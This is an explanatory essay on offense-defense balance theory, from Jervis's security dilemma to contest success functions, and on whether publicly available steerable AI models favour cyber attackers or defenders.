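# The offense-defense balance and AI models that anyone can instruct

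## What the offense-defense balance is

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, for a given objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to study land war between states. They wanted to know whether a new technology made attack or defense easier, because they suspected that war was more common when attack was easier. Cannon helped attackers by breaking castle walls, while machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders by stopping infantry in the open. Writers on computer security later asked the same question about hacking, and people now ask it about artificial intelligence.

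The AI systems at issue are steerable models, which follow their users' instructions across many kinds of task. The same model can draft a contract, tutor a student in chemistry or look for flaws in a program, and the person asking may own the program or want to break into it. Judging whether such a model makes attack or defense cheaper requires knowing which costs to compare, and scholars have disagreed about that for nearly fifty years.

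### The security dilemma

Much of the modern theory goes back to *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), an article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis asked why states that would all prefer peace still arm against each other and sometimes fight. No authority above them enforces agreements, so each must protect itself. The security dilemma is that many ways of doing so make other states less safe. Bars on the windows of a house protect the householder without threatening the neighbours. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade, whatever the British intended.

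Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether observers can tell offensive means from defensive ones.

Jervis distinguished two meanings of "advantage." The first, the efficacy of investment, is about whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second, first-strike advantage, is about whether it is better, with the forces both sides already have, to attack first or wait to be attacked.

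Whether an arms race fades or escalates depends on how much a state must spend on defense to offset a rival's spending on offense. Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense. If one state adds $100 million to its forces, its neighbor can restore its own security with $50 million. The first state responds with $25 million, and the increases keep shrinking until the two have spent about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar instead takes $1.50, the increases grow from $100 million to $150 million, then $225 million, and continue to rise.

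First-strike advantage matters most in a crisis. By Jervis's account, leaders on both sides in 1914 believed that whoever attacked first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilization, and each side knew the other believed it. This belief was enough to create pressure to strike, even though it was mistaken. Trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and if the generals had known this, they would have hurried to their own trenches.

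Most later writers have focused on the efficacy of investment. In 1998, the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept their proposal in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019).

The other variable, distinguishability, is whether an observer can tell means of attack from means of defense. Where observers can, a state may protect itself without frightening its neighbors, and it gets some warning when a neighbor starts buying equipment for attack. Forts are mostly defensive because they cannot advance. Russia's broad railway gauge was also mostly defensive, since it complicated the supply of any invading army. Heavy mobile artillery mostly helps an attacker. Much equipment falls in between. Even anti-aircraft weapons, which look purely defensive, can support an attack, and Egypt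 could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover the battlefield. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought it hopeless to try to draw the distinction, since the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that many cases are clear even if the line is blurred.

Combining the two variables gives Jervis's four worlds:

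| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible policies |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that Europe before the First World War came close to the doubly dangerous case. He thought most of history was closer to the case where defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike.

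In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) used the framework to make a firmer prediction, that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Easy conquest tempts greedy states, and it also pushes nervous ones to seize buffer territory, hide their plans and race to arm. It makes surprise more valuable too. Suppose a sudden strike turns a rival's two-to-one superiority into a two-to-one inferiority. If conquest takes a three-to-one advantage, neither side can conquer the other before or after the strike. If one and a half to one is enough, the rival could have conquered the attacker before the strike, and the attacker can conquer the rival after it. First-strike advantage therefore depends partly on the efficacy of investment, though it is still useful to treat the two separately.

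Van Evera uses "offense dominant" to mean only that offense is easier than usual, since conquering is almost never easier than defending. He also considers an objection to the prediction, which he takes from the political scientist James Fearon. If easy conquest means that the loser of a war may lose everything, leaders should become more cautious. Van Evera grants that this logic seems sound but answers that very few leaders in history have reasoned that way.

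### Ratios, probabilities and the contest success function

The usual measure of the balance is a ratio of costs. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote a 1995 definition by the security studies scholar Sean Lynn-Jones, under which the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million in military capabilities to successfully attack a defending state that has invested $1 million. Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Van Evera accepts this kind of ratio but also offers a second measure, the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer and subjugate a target with comparable resources.

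Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the ratios rest on assumptions. One is that the ratio stays the same at every level of spending, so if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, it needs $6 million to overcome $2 million. That may not be true. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this assumption by defining the ratio at a particular level of defensive spending, so the balance can change with what the defender spends. Both definitions also assume that an attack either works or fails, and that spending alone determines which. This fits poorly with campaigns to break electricity grids or steal files, which may partly succeed, or succeed by luck.

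Their remedy is the contest success function, a formula that economists use to study competition and conflict. It gives an attack's expected success from the attacker's and the defender's investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S is the degree of success. E[S] is the expected value of S, the average result if the same contest were repeated many times. The analyst has to choose the units. For an invasion, S might be the area captured, its economic value, or one for victory and zero for defeat. A and D might be dollars, armored divisions, or the sacrifice each side makes to pay for them. Dollars are easier to count, but sacrifice is often closer to what strategists care about.

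Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack either succeeds or fails, and that the attacker's chance of success is F(A, D) = A / (A + 3D), where A is the attacker's spending and D is the defender's. If the defender spends $1 million, the attacker must spend $3 million for a 50 percent chance of success and $9 million for a 75 percent chance. If both spend the same amount, the attacker's chance is 25 percent. "3:1", "9:1" and "25 percent" therefore all correctly describe the same conflict, and a spending ratio means very little unless the chance of success is given with it.

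Garfinkel and Dafoe accordingly define two measures. What they call ratio-for-success fixes the result, at a level written here as s, and asks about the spending:

D / min{A : F(A, D) = s}

This is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect success s. It inverts Lynn-Jones's ratio, so a higher number means an easier attack. For an even chance of success, the invented formula gives one third. Their other measure, success-from-a-ratio, generalizes Van Evera's probability. It fixes what each side spends and measures how well the attacker does, for example when both spend the same amount. Neither measure changes as budgets grow in the invented formula, but in Garfinkel and Dafoe's own models of invasion and hacking, the balance depends on how much each side spends.

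### Why there is no single balance

A contest success function describes a particular contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that most talk of "the" balance through history has concerned European states trying to capture territory from one another. The balance may be different if the objective, the form of conflict or the actors change.

Nuclear weapons show how much the offense-defense balance depends on the attacker's objective. No state can reliably protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, so an attacker that wants to destroy cities has the advantage. The result is nearly the opposite when the attacker wants to take a nuclear power's territory, because it would face destruction in turn. Jervis calls this a triumph of deterrence and treats its effects as equivalent to those of a defensive advantage.

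The balance can also depend on the form of conflict. When war broke out in 1914, the armies rushed at each other on land, where offense was supposed to have the advantage. The same governments' navies prepared to defend, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications gave the defender the advantage at sea.

Van Evera distinguishes between actors, contrasting the United States, which is large and protected by oceans, with Israel, whose industry and population lie largely on exposed frontiers. Glaser and Kaufmann take this distinction furthest by calculating two balances for every pair of states, one for each direction of attack.

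### What critics dispute

*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) describes a literature in which supporters regarded the theory as established and opponents were surprised that it still had supporters. They disagreed partly because they were arguing about different quantities. Jervis and the political scientist George Quester roughly meant a single worldwide balance that depends on the available technology. Van Evera adds doctrine, geography, alliances and popular support for governments. Glaser and Kaufmann count technology, geography and nationalism, but only for one pair of states at a time. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military operations, puts most of the weight on how well armies use their forces, such as whether attackers disperse and conceal their troops and whether defenders keep a mobile reserve.

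A purely technological definition of the balance is simple but may explain little, since states with the same weapons fight very differently. Van Evera's broad version explains more, partly because it includes more factors. Richard Betts criticized it as a "gross megavariable" that mixes the balance with relative power. Other critics argued that if the balance includes everything that makes conquest feasible, the claim that feasible conquest leads to war is nearly true by definition. Several scholars also tested versions of the theory against the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars, and concluded that it failed.

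Van Evera replied by challenging the critics to find errors in his coding of the historical cases, which he maintains support the theory. Lynn-Jones responded to the charge that nobody can measure the balance by drawing a comparison with inflation. Everyone understands rising prices, but the official index tracks a basket of goods that most people do not regularly buy. Governments still rely on it because it shows a trend. He imagined a similar measure for war. Each year the US Army would stage mock battles at its training center in the California desert, give the defending commander a fixed budget, and raise the attacking commander's budget until the attack won at some set rate, perhaps 70 or 90 percent of the time. The attacking budget needed to reach that rate would be that year's measure of the balance.

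That is a sensible reply on measurement, and the exercise would in effect estimate one point on a contest success function. It does less for the theory's predictions, because the exercise holds skill constant, while skill varies in real wars. Lynn-Jones acknowledged that even nuclear weapons, the clearest case of a defensive advantage, gave mixed evidence for those predictions. The superpowers never fought each other directly, but they ran a vigorous arms race that such an advantage should have made unnecessary. He advised choosing the definition that suits the question instead of looking for a single correct one.

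### Skill and the case of hacking

The doubt about technology is strongest in computer security, and explaining why requires a few terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using it. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but it takes effect only once users install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the defender does not, named for the zero days the defender has had to fix it.

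Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that no general statement that hacking favors one side can be right, although many policymakers and analysts hold that it favors the attacker. The balance depends mainly on how skillfully particular adversaries manage complex technology and on how complicated their goals are. It also has to include what each side stands to gain, so Slayton compares the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's.

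Slayton's policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) attributes most of the apparent offensive advantage to attackers' simpler goals and defenders' poor management. It accepts the best argument on the other side, which is that complexity by itself helps the attacker. If an attacker and a defender both search a large, complex system for randomly scattered vulnerabilities, one to exploit them and the other to patch them, the defender is unlikely to find every flaw first. But organizations can offset much of this advantage by checking for common errors before release, scanning continually and installing updates. They also have complete access to their own systems, which the attacker lacks.

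Slayton's evidence is a study of Stuxnet, the US-Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities in 2010. Slayton estimates that it cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders tens of millions, and that it delayed the Iranian program by less than three months. The attackers' largest expense was intelligence, because sabotaging a centrifuge requires knowing the pressures and settings its engineers use. Much of that knowledge isn't stored on any computer, so the attackers needed human spies. But both sides valued the program at something like $10 billion a year, far more than Stuxnet cost either of them, and the attackers went ahead despite a cost ratio heavily against them.

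Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton replied in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that influential cases deserve study whether or not they are typical, and pointed to the blackouts that Russian hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. That is a reason to study Stuxnet, but it doesn't make the case representative. Stuxnet shows that one operation with a physical goal was expensive, but it doesn't show how much stealing data costs. Slayton agrees that breaking into information systems is easy and fairly cheap.

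Valeriano and Slayton also disagreed about whether anyone could estimate a contest success function for hacking. Valeriano hoped to get probabilities from public breaches and war games. Slayton replied that victims conceal many breaches and that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. An organizer of a US National Security Agency exercise told Slayton that the staff did not count intrusion attempts, because recording them would distract the people making them.

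A defender of the older theory can accept most of Slayton's findings. Van Evera had already written that technology is "only one part of the picture". Glaser and Kaufmann leave skill out by assuming that each side makes the best choices open to it, so that the balance doesn't just measure which side is more competent. Lynn-Jones similarly argues against Biddle that skill may belong in the measure of a state's power. The disagreement is partly about where to count skill, but it affects predictions. If skill is not part of the balance, badly run organizations can keep losing even when a technology favors defense in principle.

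Some critics would drop the concept for hacking. An essay from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, calls the terms "virtually useless" there because the same operators and moves serve both offense and defense, as in the US strategy of "defend forward". Lynn-Jones answered the equivalent complaint about tanks by arguing that the theory does not depend on sorting weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. Even if both sides use identical tools, one can still estimate the resources a given attacker needs to reach a given goal against a given defender.

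One can ask whether a new technology shifts the balance toward attackers or defenders without first settling who is ahead today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean toward the view that offense has the advantage, though without a consensus. It leaves that dispute open and looks for ways AI could make hacking more or less favorable to attackers than it is now. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from automation than attackers do.

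## What carries over from states to publicly available AI models

Offense-defense theory describes states that watch each other's armies, and early writing on AI also focused on states. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how drone swarms and tools for finding vulnerabilities would affect arms races and war between states. By contrast, a publicly available model that anyone can instruct has millions of users. Most of them don't want to attack anyone, and many of the attackers are individuals or small groups.

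The theory assumes that a conflict has two sides, that each can observe the other's forces and retaliate, and that no higher authority keeps order. Its conclusions apply to publicly available models only as far as these assumptions do.

### Telling attack from defense

Jervis looked for the difference between attack and defense mainly in equipment, such as forts and artillery. But every user of a steerable model has the same equipment, so an observer has to judge the request, and many requests don't reveal whether the user is attacking or defending. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code." The programmer who wrote the code might ask this to fix it, but an intruder who has copied the code might use the same words, including "my," to find a way to break in.

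This ambiguity can feed an arms race between states, but a company that scans its own software does not alarm other companies. With publicly available AI models, the harm is that the provider is less able to choose whom it helps, because it cannot refuse intruders without also refusing programmers.

Arms control scholars have already extended the concept partway to this problem. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe redefine distinguishability as how easily a technology's military uses can be told from its civilian ones. They add a second property, integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Their survey of 24 technologies suggests that states can often reach agreements when a technology is either hard to distinguish or highly integrated, but not both. A plant that makes fuel for nuclear power stations can also make material for bombs, but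 such plants stand apart from the rest of the economy, so governments could admit inspectors without exposing much else. By the late 1970s, space technology was widely used and its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, and American and Soviet talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons failed. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies their framework to foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, and looks for clues to a state's intentions at four points:

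- **Inputs.** Computing power for climate modeling can also run military simulations, though computing power is still the most promising input to track.
- **Capabilities.** The more general a model is, the less it costs to convert to military use.
- **Use cases.** An army could turn a customer-service system into a tool for analyzing intelligence.
- **Deployment.** Company policies and government rules affect who uses a model and how visible that use is.

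Hickey writes about rival states. With private users, inputs and capabilities barely help distinguish a programmer from an intruder, because both use a model that someone else has trained. Any clues have to come from how people use the model and the terms on which the provider offers it.

In earlier work on 3D printing in nuclear programs, Volpe concludes that the technology could make peaceful and military programs either harder or easier to tell apart. In an ordinary factory, molds and special tools are clues to what the workers are making. A 3D printer looks much the same whatever it builds, and it works from a digital file that a smuggler can send by email. But manufacturers already fit some printers with sensors that report back for business reasons, and inspectors could use such records to confirm that a plant makes only reactor parts.

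When an AI model runs on its provider's computers, the provider can keep a record of every request, as the maker of a networked printer can. When anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, users can run it where nobody else sees their requests. Even a complete record may not show what a request was for. In one scenario in Volpe's article, an inspector finds a file for printing a plutonium sphere, and the company says the file was for an experiment unrelated to weapons.

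### Refusals and identity checks

Providers use safeguards partly to restore distinguishability. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and runs automated monitors for suspicious activity. These measures work best when a request's content reveals its purpose. They are less effective for a request like the one about code, which doesn't show whether the user has permission to examine the system. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions have made legitimate security work harder for this reason.

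Under its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which began as a pilot in February 2026, OpenAI therefore considers the user as well as the request. OpenAI intends the access for defensive work on systems that users own, operate or are explicitly authorized to test. Eligible users receive fewer refusals. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a limited preview of a separate cybersecurity model.

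In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people send an identical request, and ten of them are intruders. A provider that sees only the text must help all of them or none. If an identity check admits 800 of the 990 legitimate users and one of the ten intruders, the intruders' share of those receiving help falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 801. But the check also excludes 190 legitimate users, perhaps because they work alone and cannot easily prove what they do. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm the nine excluded intruders would have done and how much protection the 190 would have provided.

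An identity check also confirms who someone is more reliably than it predicts what they will do. It doesn't limit the use of models that people can download and run themselves. When OpenAI announced the program, it expected many models with strong hacking abilities, including some with open weights, to become widely available soon.

### Society as the defender

The usual theory compares one attacker with one defender, but releasing a model affects everyone its users might harm or protect, including people who never use it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) therefore treats society as a whole as the defender. The paper calls an application offensive if it puts society at greater risk and defensive if it makes society safer. It describes the underlying technology as largely neutral, and a given model may favor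 attack in one field and defense in another.

They propose six factors that influence which kind of use spreads, and illustrate them with the example of disinformation. The table applies their reasoning to a campaign of false medical advice.

| Factor | What it covers | Effect on the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw capability** | What the model can do, before any safeguards | Medical knowledge makes false advice convincing even to professionals, but also helps fact-checkers find subtle errors |
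| **Accessibility and control** | Who can use the model, and how closely they can direct it | A cheap model with few restrictions lets almost anyone produce the advice and imitate a chosen style |
| **Adaptability** | How easily users can modify the model | Campaigners can train away its safeguards; fact-checkers can train it to recognize new tactics |
| **Proliferation and release** | How the model spreads | After an open release, developers can hardly trace misuse; a provider that runs the model itself can watch for it |
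| **Safeguards** | Refusals, filters, monitoring and audits | Filters block some of the advice, and monitors may notice one account producing unusual amounts of text |
| **Sociotechnical context** | Politics, regulation and public awareness | International tension gives more people a motive; labeling rules help readers judge, if someone enforces them |

The factors also affect one another. Tight control over access can limit the harm from a very capable model, while easy modification can undo its safeguards. Corsi and colleagues say that interventions may have the most influence when they target access, safeguards and the wider context.

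This is a useful checklist for a release, but it cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain. The factors have no units or weights, and Corsi and colleagues leave measuring them to later research. The disinformation example also gives more attention to attack than to defense. Its discussion of access and release covers almost nothing but misuse, although Corsi and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that openly available models help with content moderation.

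Treating society as one party is also a problem. A contest success function takes the defender's investment as an input. A state can choose how much to invest because it has a government and a budget, but society has no common budget for defending itself. If a bank improves its security and thieves turn to pensioners instead, total spending on defense has risen, but the pensioners are worse off. It would be more accurate to treat a model's release as changing many separate contests, each with its own attacker, defender and stakes, and then add up the harm. The total depends on how many attackers there are and whether they gain more from the model than their targets do.

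### Deterring attackers who are not states

Nuclear deterrence relies on the victim's ability to threaten the attacking state's territory, population and government. The threat works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. Someone who uses a model to steal money or spread lies may be unknown to the victim and live in another country. Corsi and colleagues point out that people behind disinformation can work across borders in relative anonymity and run little risk of punishment where regulation is weak. Against such people, the threat of retaliation cannot make up for a weak defense, so the costs of attack and defense matter more than they do between nuclear powers.

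But most criminals, unlike states, live under a government that can arrest them, so attribution can restrain crime even when it usually fails. Suppose that a fraud brings in $5,000 on average, and that the fraudster would pay $200,000 to avoid the likely prison sentence. If the police catch one offender in a hundred, the expected punishment is equivalent to losing $2,000, and the fraud is worth committing. If they catch one in twenty, the expected punishment rises to $10,000, and the fraud is no longer worth committing. These figures are invented, and real offenders may misjudge the odds or ignore them.

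A steerable model can alter both parts of this calculation. It may make a fraud more likely to succeed or help the fraudster hide, but it may also help investigators go through evidence. Identity checks also help investigators, because a provider that knows its customers can give them a name. Investigations and identity checks do not deter someone who runs a downloaded model in a country whose police will not cooperate, or someone who does not care about being punished. Good defenses can still discourage such people by making failure likely, even if no one identifies the attacker.

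Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI, since governments can hardly verify limits on AI itself. Criminal law already works largely this way for individuals. The drawback they identify is that a response comes only after the damage. That may be acceptable for fraud, where a court can sometimes order the money returned, but it is a poor safeguard against the release of a dangerous pathogen.

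Private attackers present no obvious target for retaliation. This is a good reason to doubt that deterrence between states carries over to them, but it doesn't show that they can't be deterred. How much law enforcement restrains people who would misuse AI models is an empirical question. Corsi and colleagues argue that enforceable rules deter misuse, but they give no figures for arrests or for attacks that people decided against.

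### Is easier attack always worse?

Jervis and Van Evera both associate offensive advantage with danger. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe agree up to a point, but argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that the welfare of states falls as attack becomes easier and then partly recovers.

Their model has two identical states. In each period, both divide their resources between consumption and arms, see what the other has bought, and decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, the game continues. If there is a war, the loser disappears for good, while the winner takes everything in dispute and never needs arms again. The attacker's chance of winning is

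p = mA / (mA + D)

where A is the attacker's arms, D is the defender's, and m is the offense-defense balance. The invented formula used earlier, A / (A + 3D), is the case where m is one third.

When m is very small, attacks usually fail and a modest stock of arms is enough to deter them. As m rises, each state has to spend more on arms to keep the other from attacking. That money can't go to consumption or investment, so both states become poorer. Once m is high enough, no level of arms they can afford will deter an attack, and they go to war.

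Once offense has the advantage, with m above 1, further increases in m make war less costly in two ways. First, extra arms matter less relative to the advantage of attacking, so states that care enough about present consumption buy fewer of them. If both sides have equal arms, a 1 percent increase in the attacker's arms raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points when m is 1, but by only 0.09 points when m is 9. Second, wars become shorter. In the fullest version of the model, a war is a series of operations, each ending in stalemate with probability 1 / (m + 1), so the expected number of operations falls from two when m is 1 to 1.1 when m is 10.

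Bressler and colleagues give Japan as one historical example. Warlords there fought for more than a century because none could conquer and hold much territory. Siege cannon and large permanent armies made conquest easier, three successive rulers unified the country by about 1600, and a long peace followed. Bressler and colleagues do not recommend offensive advantage. In their model, states are best off when defense is strong, and the result disappears if the losses from war exceed the value of victory. They warn that governments have often expected quick victories and got long wars, and they consider voluntary union better than conquest.

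The downward half of the U carries over fairly well to non-state attackers. If breaking into computers becomes easier, hospitals have to spend more on security, which leaves less money for treating patients. The mechanism is a little different from the one between states, because a hospital's security threatens nobody and the hospital doesn't want to attack first.

The recovery in the model occurs because war ends the contest, but hacking doesn't end it. A hacker who fails usually loses little and can try again, and one who succeeds leaves the victim in place for other hackers to attack. Quick, decisive attacks therefore don't save society anything, because they free the attacker to move on to another target. Defenders might still use fewer resources by giving up protection that rarely works, but they would suffer the resulting losses repeatedly, whereas the states in the model fight only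 one war.

Part of the gain in the model comes from replacing two armed rivals with a single authority. Most private attackers already live under such an authority, so a comparable gain would have to come from better policing or closer cooperation between governments. A wave of successful attacks might prompt these changes, but they would be a political choice that the model does not predict.

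## What happens when attackers and defenders use the same model

Publicly available models might not make attacks easier, because defenders can use them too. If a model makes intruders and security teams each ten times as productive, the two gains may seem to cancel out.

### The cancelling-out argument

One family of contest success functions makes this argument precise. Suppose that an attacker's chance of success is

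F(A, D) = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

A and D are the effective effort of the attacker and the defender, so a tool that doubles either side's productivity doubles its A or D. The exponent m, which is unrelated to the m in Bressler and colleagues' formula, determines how strongly a difference in effort affects the result. The economist Gordon Tullock devised functions of this kind to study rent-seeking, in which firms spend money competing for government favors. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes the version with m = 1 as well suited to cybersecurity investment, where a contestant can partly succeed.

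In this family, the attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the two efforts. The attacker's odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (A/D)^m. If a model multiplies the attacker's effort by u and the defender's by v, the odds change by a factor of (u/v)^m. These multipliers are each side's uplift. When they are equal, the odds stay the same, however powerful the model is.

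With m = 1, A = 1 and D = 3, the attacker succeeds 25 percent of the time. If both sides gain tenfold, the chance is 10 / (10 + 30), which is still 25 percent. If attackers gain tenfold and defenders only threefold, it rises to 10 / (10 + 9), or about 53 percent. If defenders gain tenfold and attackers threefold, it falls to 9 percent. A higher exponent makes unequal uplift matter more. With m = 2, a tenfold gain for attackers and a threefold gain for defenders raise the chance of success from 10 to 55 percent.

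The cancelling-out argument holds only if the AI model helps attackers and defenders equally and the outcome depends only on the ratio of their efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasion and hacking do not meet the second condition, because equal growth in both sides' efforts can shift the balance.

Equal access to a model doesn't guarantee equal uplift. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (2026) gives a mathematical reason: if results don't rise in proportion to effort, multiplying both sides' effort by the same number may not multiply their results equally. For example, each side's results might keep pace with its effort up to 12 units and then stop, because people have to approve each change and can't approve any more. A tenfold increase in effort then raises the attacker's results from 1 to 10, but the defender's from 3 to only 12. If the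 attacker's chance of success equals its share of the combined results, it rises from 25 to 45 percent.

### Why attackers may gain more

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. His first reason, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), is that attackers can more easily tell whether they have succeeded. An exploit either works or fails, and malware contacts its operator once it has infected a machine, so an automated system can keep trying until it gets such a signal. Defensive work often has no clear end point because it is hard to confirm that a network is safe.

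Chismon also argues that mistakes can be worse for defenders, who work on live systems, than for attackers, whose attack may simply fail. A bad patch can cut off employees who connect from home, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. This limits defenders to human speed, while attackers no longer have to wait for anyone.

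Clear signals help in training as well as in use. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) points out that developers can check automatically whether a model has found and exploited a flaw, so they can generate many practice tasks and reward success. Withers adds that the intermediate steps of an intrusion are much harder to score, such as whether exploring the network brought the intruder closer to the goal. Defenders share some of the benefit. When a program crashes on a certain input, the crash shows anyone looking for the flaw that it exists, and a programmer can rerun the exploit to see whether a patch stops it. The asymmetry Chismon describes is therefore greatest in live networks and smaller in finding and fixing flaws in code.

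Attackers who tolerate failure can also succeed with a less capable model. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents do not need to be expert hackers to be effective, since criminals already accept repeated failure and need only a few successes to profit when attempts are cheap. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a March 2026 NCSC finding that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A defender who notices a failed attempt can block its source and warn others about the method.

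Withers's main economic argument is about the cost of running the best models. Older security software cost almost nothing to run on one more computer, which suited defenders with many computers to protect. The most capable AI models cost a significant amount each time they run, and they do better when they run for longer. In a hypothetical case where a thorough examination costs $1,000 per program, a company with 10,000 programs would pay $10 million to examine them all, while an attacker could pick 20 for $20,000.

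According to Withers, the price of a given level of ability falls by at least a factor of ten a year, so a year later the company could run the same examination for $1 million. By then, however, an attacker might be paying $1,000 per program for a newer model that finds flaws the older one missed. This argument depends on newer models continuing to find more flaws. Who pays also matters, because a software maker can examine a program once on behalf of all its customers. Withers expects the problem to be most serious against determined attackers with plenty of money.

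Evidence from 2026 shows that attackers' tools have improved, but not that attackers have pulled ahead. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites the NCSC's finding that, over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. During the summer, models from four American developers reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Yet Martin reports that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, while nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have been benefiting more, or criminals may have been slower to adopt the tools.

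### Why defenders may gain more

Despite these warnings, Withers thinks that AI tends to favor defenders slightly for now. The report gives more space to the possibility that AI favors attackers because that would be destabilizing, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger. One reason for optimism is that AI can save defenders more time than it saves attackers. Malicious software can already spread through a network faster than people can read the first alert, so there is more room to speed up the response than the attack.

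Defenders also control the networks where much of the contest happens, a point Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology develops in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. They decide which machines can communicate, what the logs record and how much computing power to spend on analysis. An intruder who wants a model's help inside a victim's network must either run the model on the victim's machines or send data out to it, and either may set off an alarm. Defenders can therefore use a larger model with fuller information, even when both sides can buy the same models.

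This advantage doesn't extend to code that anyone can read. Attackers can examine open-source software on their own computers for as long as they like, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may help them do so. A program's maker can still examine it before release, but how much this helps depends on whether both sides find the same flaws. If the defender's model finds everything the attacker's model would, an early search leaves the attacker nothing to find. If the flaws each model finds are closer to random, Slayton's point about large, complex systems applies, and Lohn adds that even a much weaker attacking model may find something the defender missed.

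DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition that tested how well models can do this work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one AI system found 77 percent of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 percent. It had the defender's usual access to the code but didn't have to install the patches on systems that people were using.

Attackers and defenders may also gain unequally from the same model because their expertise differs. Large companies already employ skilled security teams, while a small hospital or water utility may have no specialist. Lohn expects AI to help these smaller organizations most, by carrying out standard precautions that they know about but lack the staff to follow. They may gain more from a model than a professional hacker does, though the same model may also give an amateur hacker skills that were previously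 out of reach.

Finally, defenders can cooperate openly. A company that discovers a new method of attack can warn thousands of others, whereas criminals who share a method risk revealing it to defenders. Britain plans to organize this cooperation nationally through a system called Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a plan in which some agents would look for weaknesses while others defended against attacks. Each organization would control its own agents and share information in real time. The NCSC says that this will require AI reliable enough to use on working systems. Chismon, who works for the NCSC, regards that as an unsolved problem.

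### Forty-four effects without a single direction

Lohn's paper is the most systematic attempt to put such arguments together. It takes nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one from the literature on hacking, and adds 48 statements about the character of cyber conflict that Jervis collected with Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog. Lohn asks how progress in AI might strengthen or weaken each argument and statement, and lists 44 effects in five groups.

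| Group | Effects | An example that favors attackers | An example that favors defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digital ecosystem** | 11 | AI writes more code, which defenders have to protect | AI helps people understand complex systems |
| **Hardening** | 10 | Attackers exploit more flaws that are difficult to patch | AI rewrites insecure code |
| **Tactics** | 8 | Attackers can launch more attacks | AI inspects more alerts |
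| **Incentives and opportunity** | 4 | Beginners can attempt attacks that were too hard for them | AI connects scattered clues about who is responsible |
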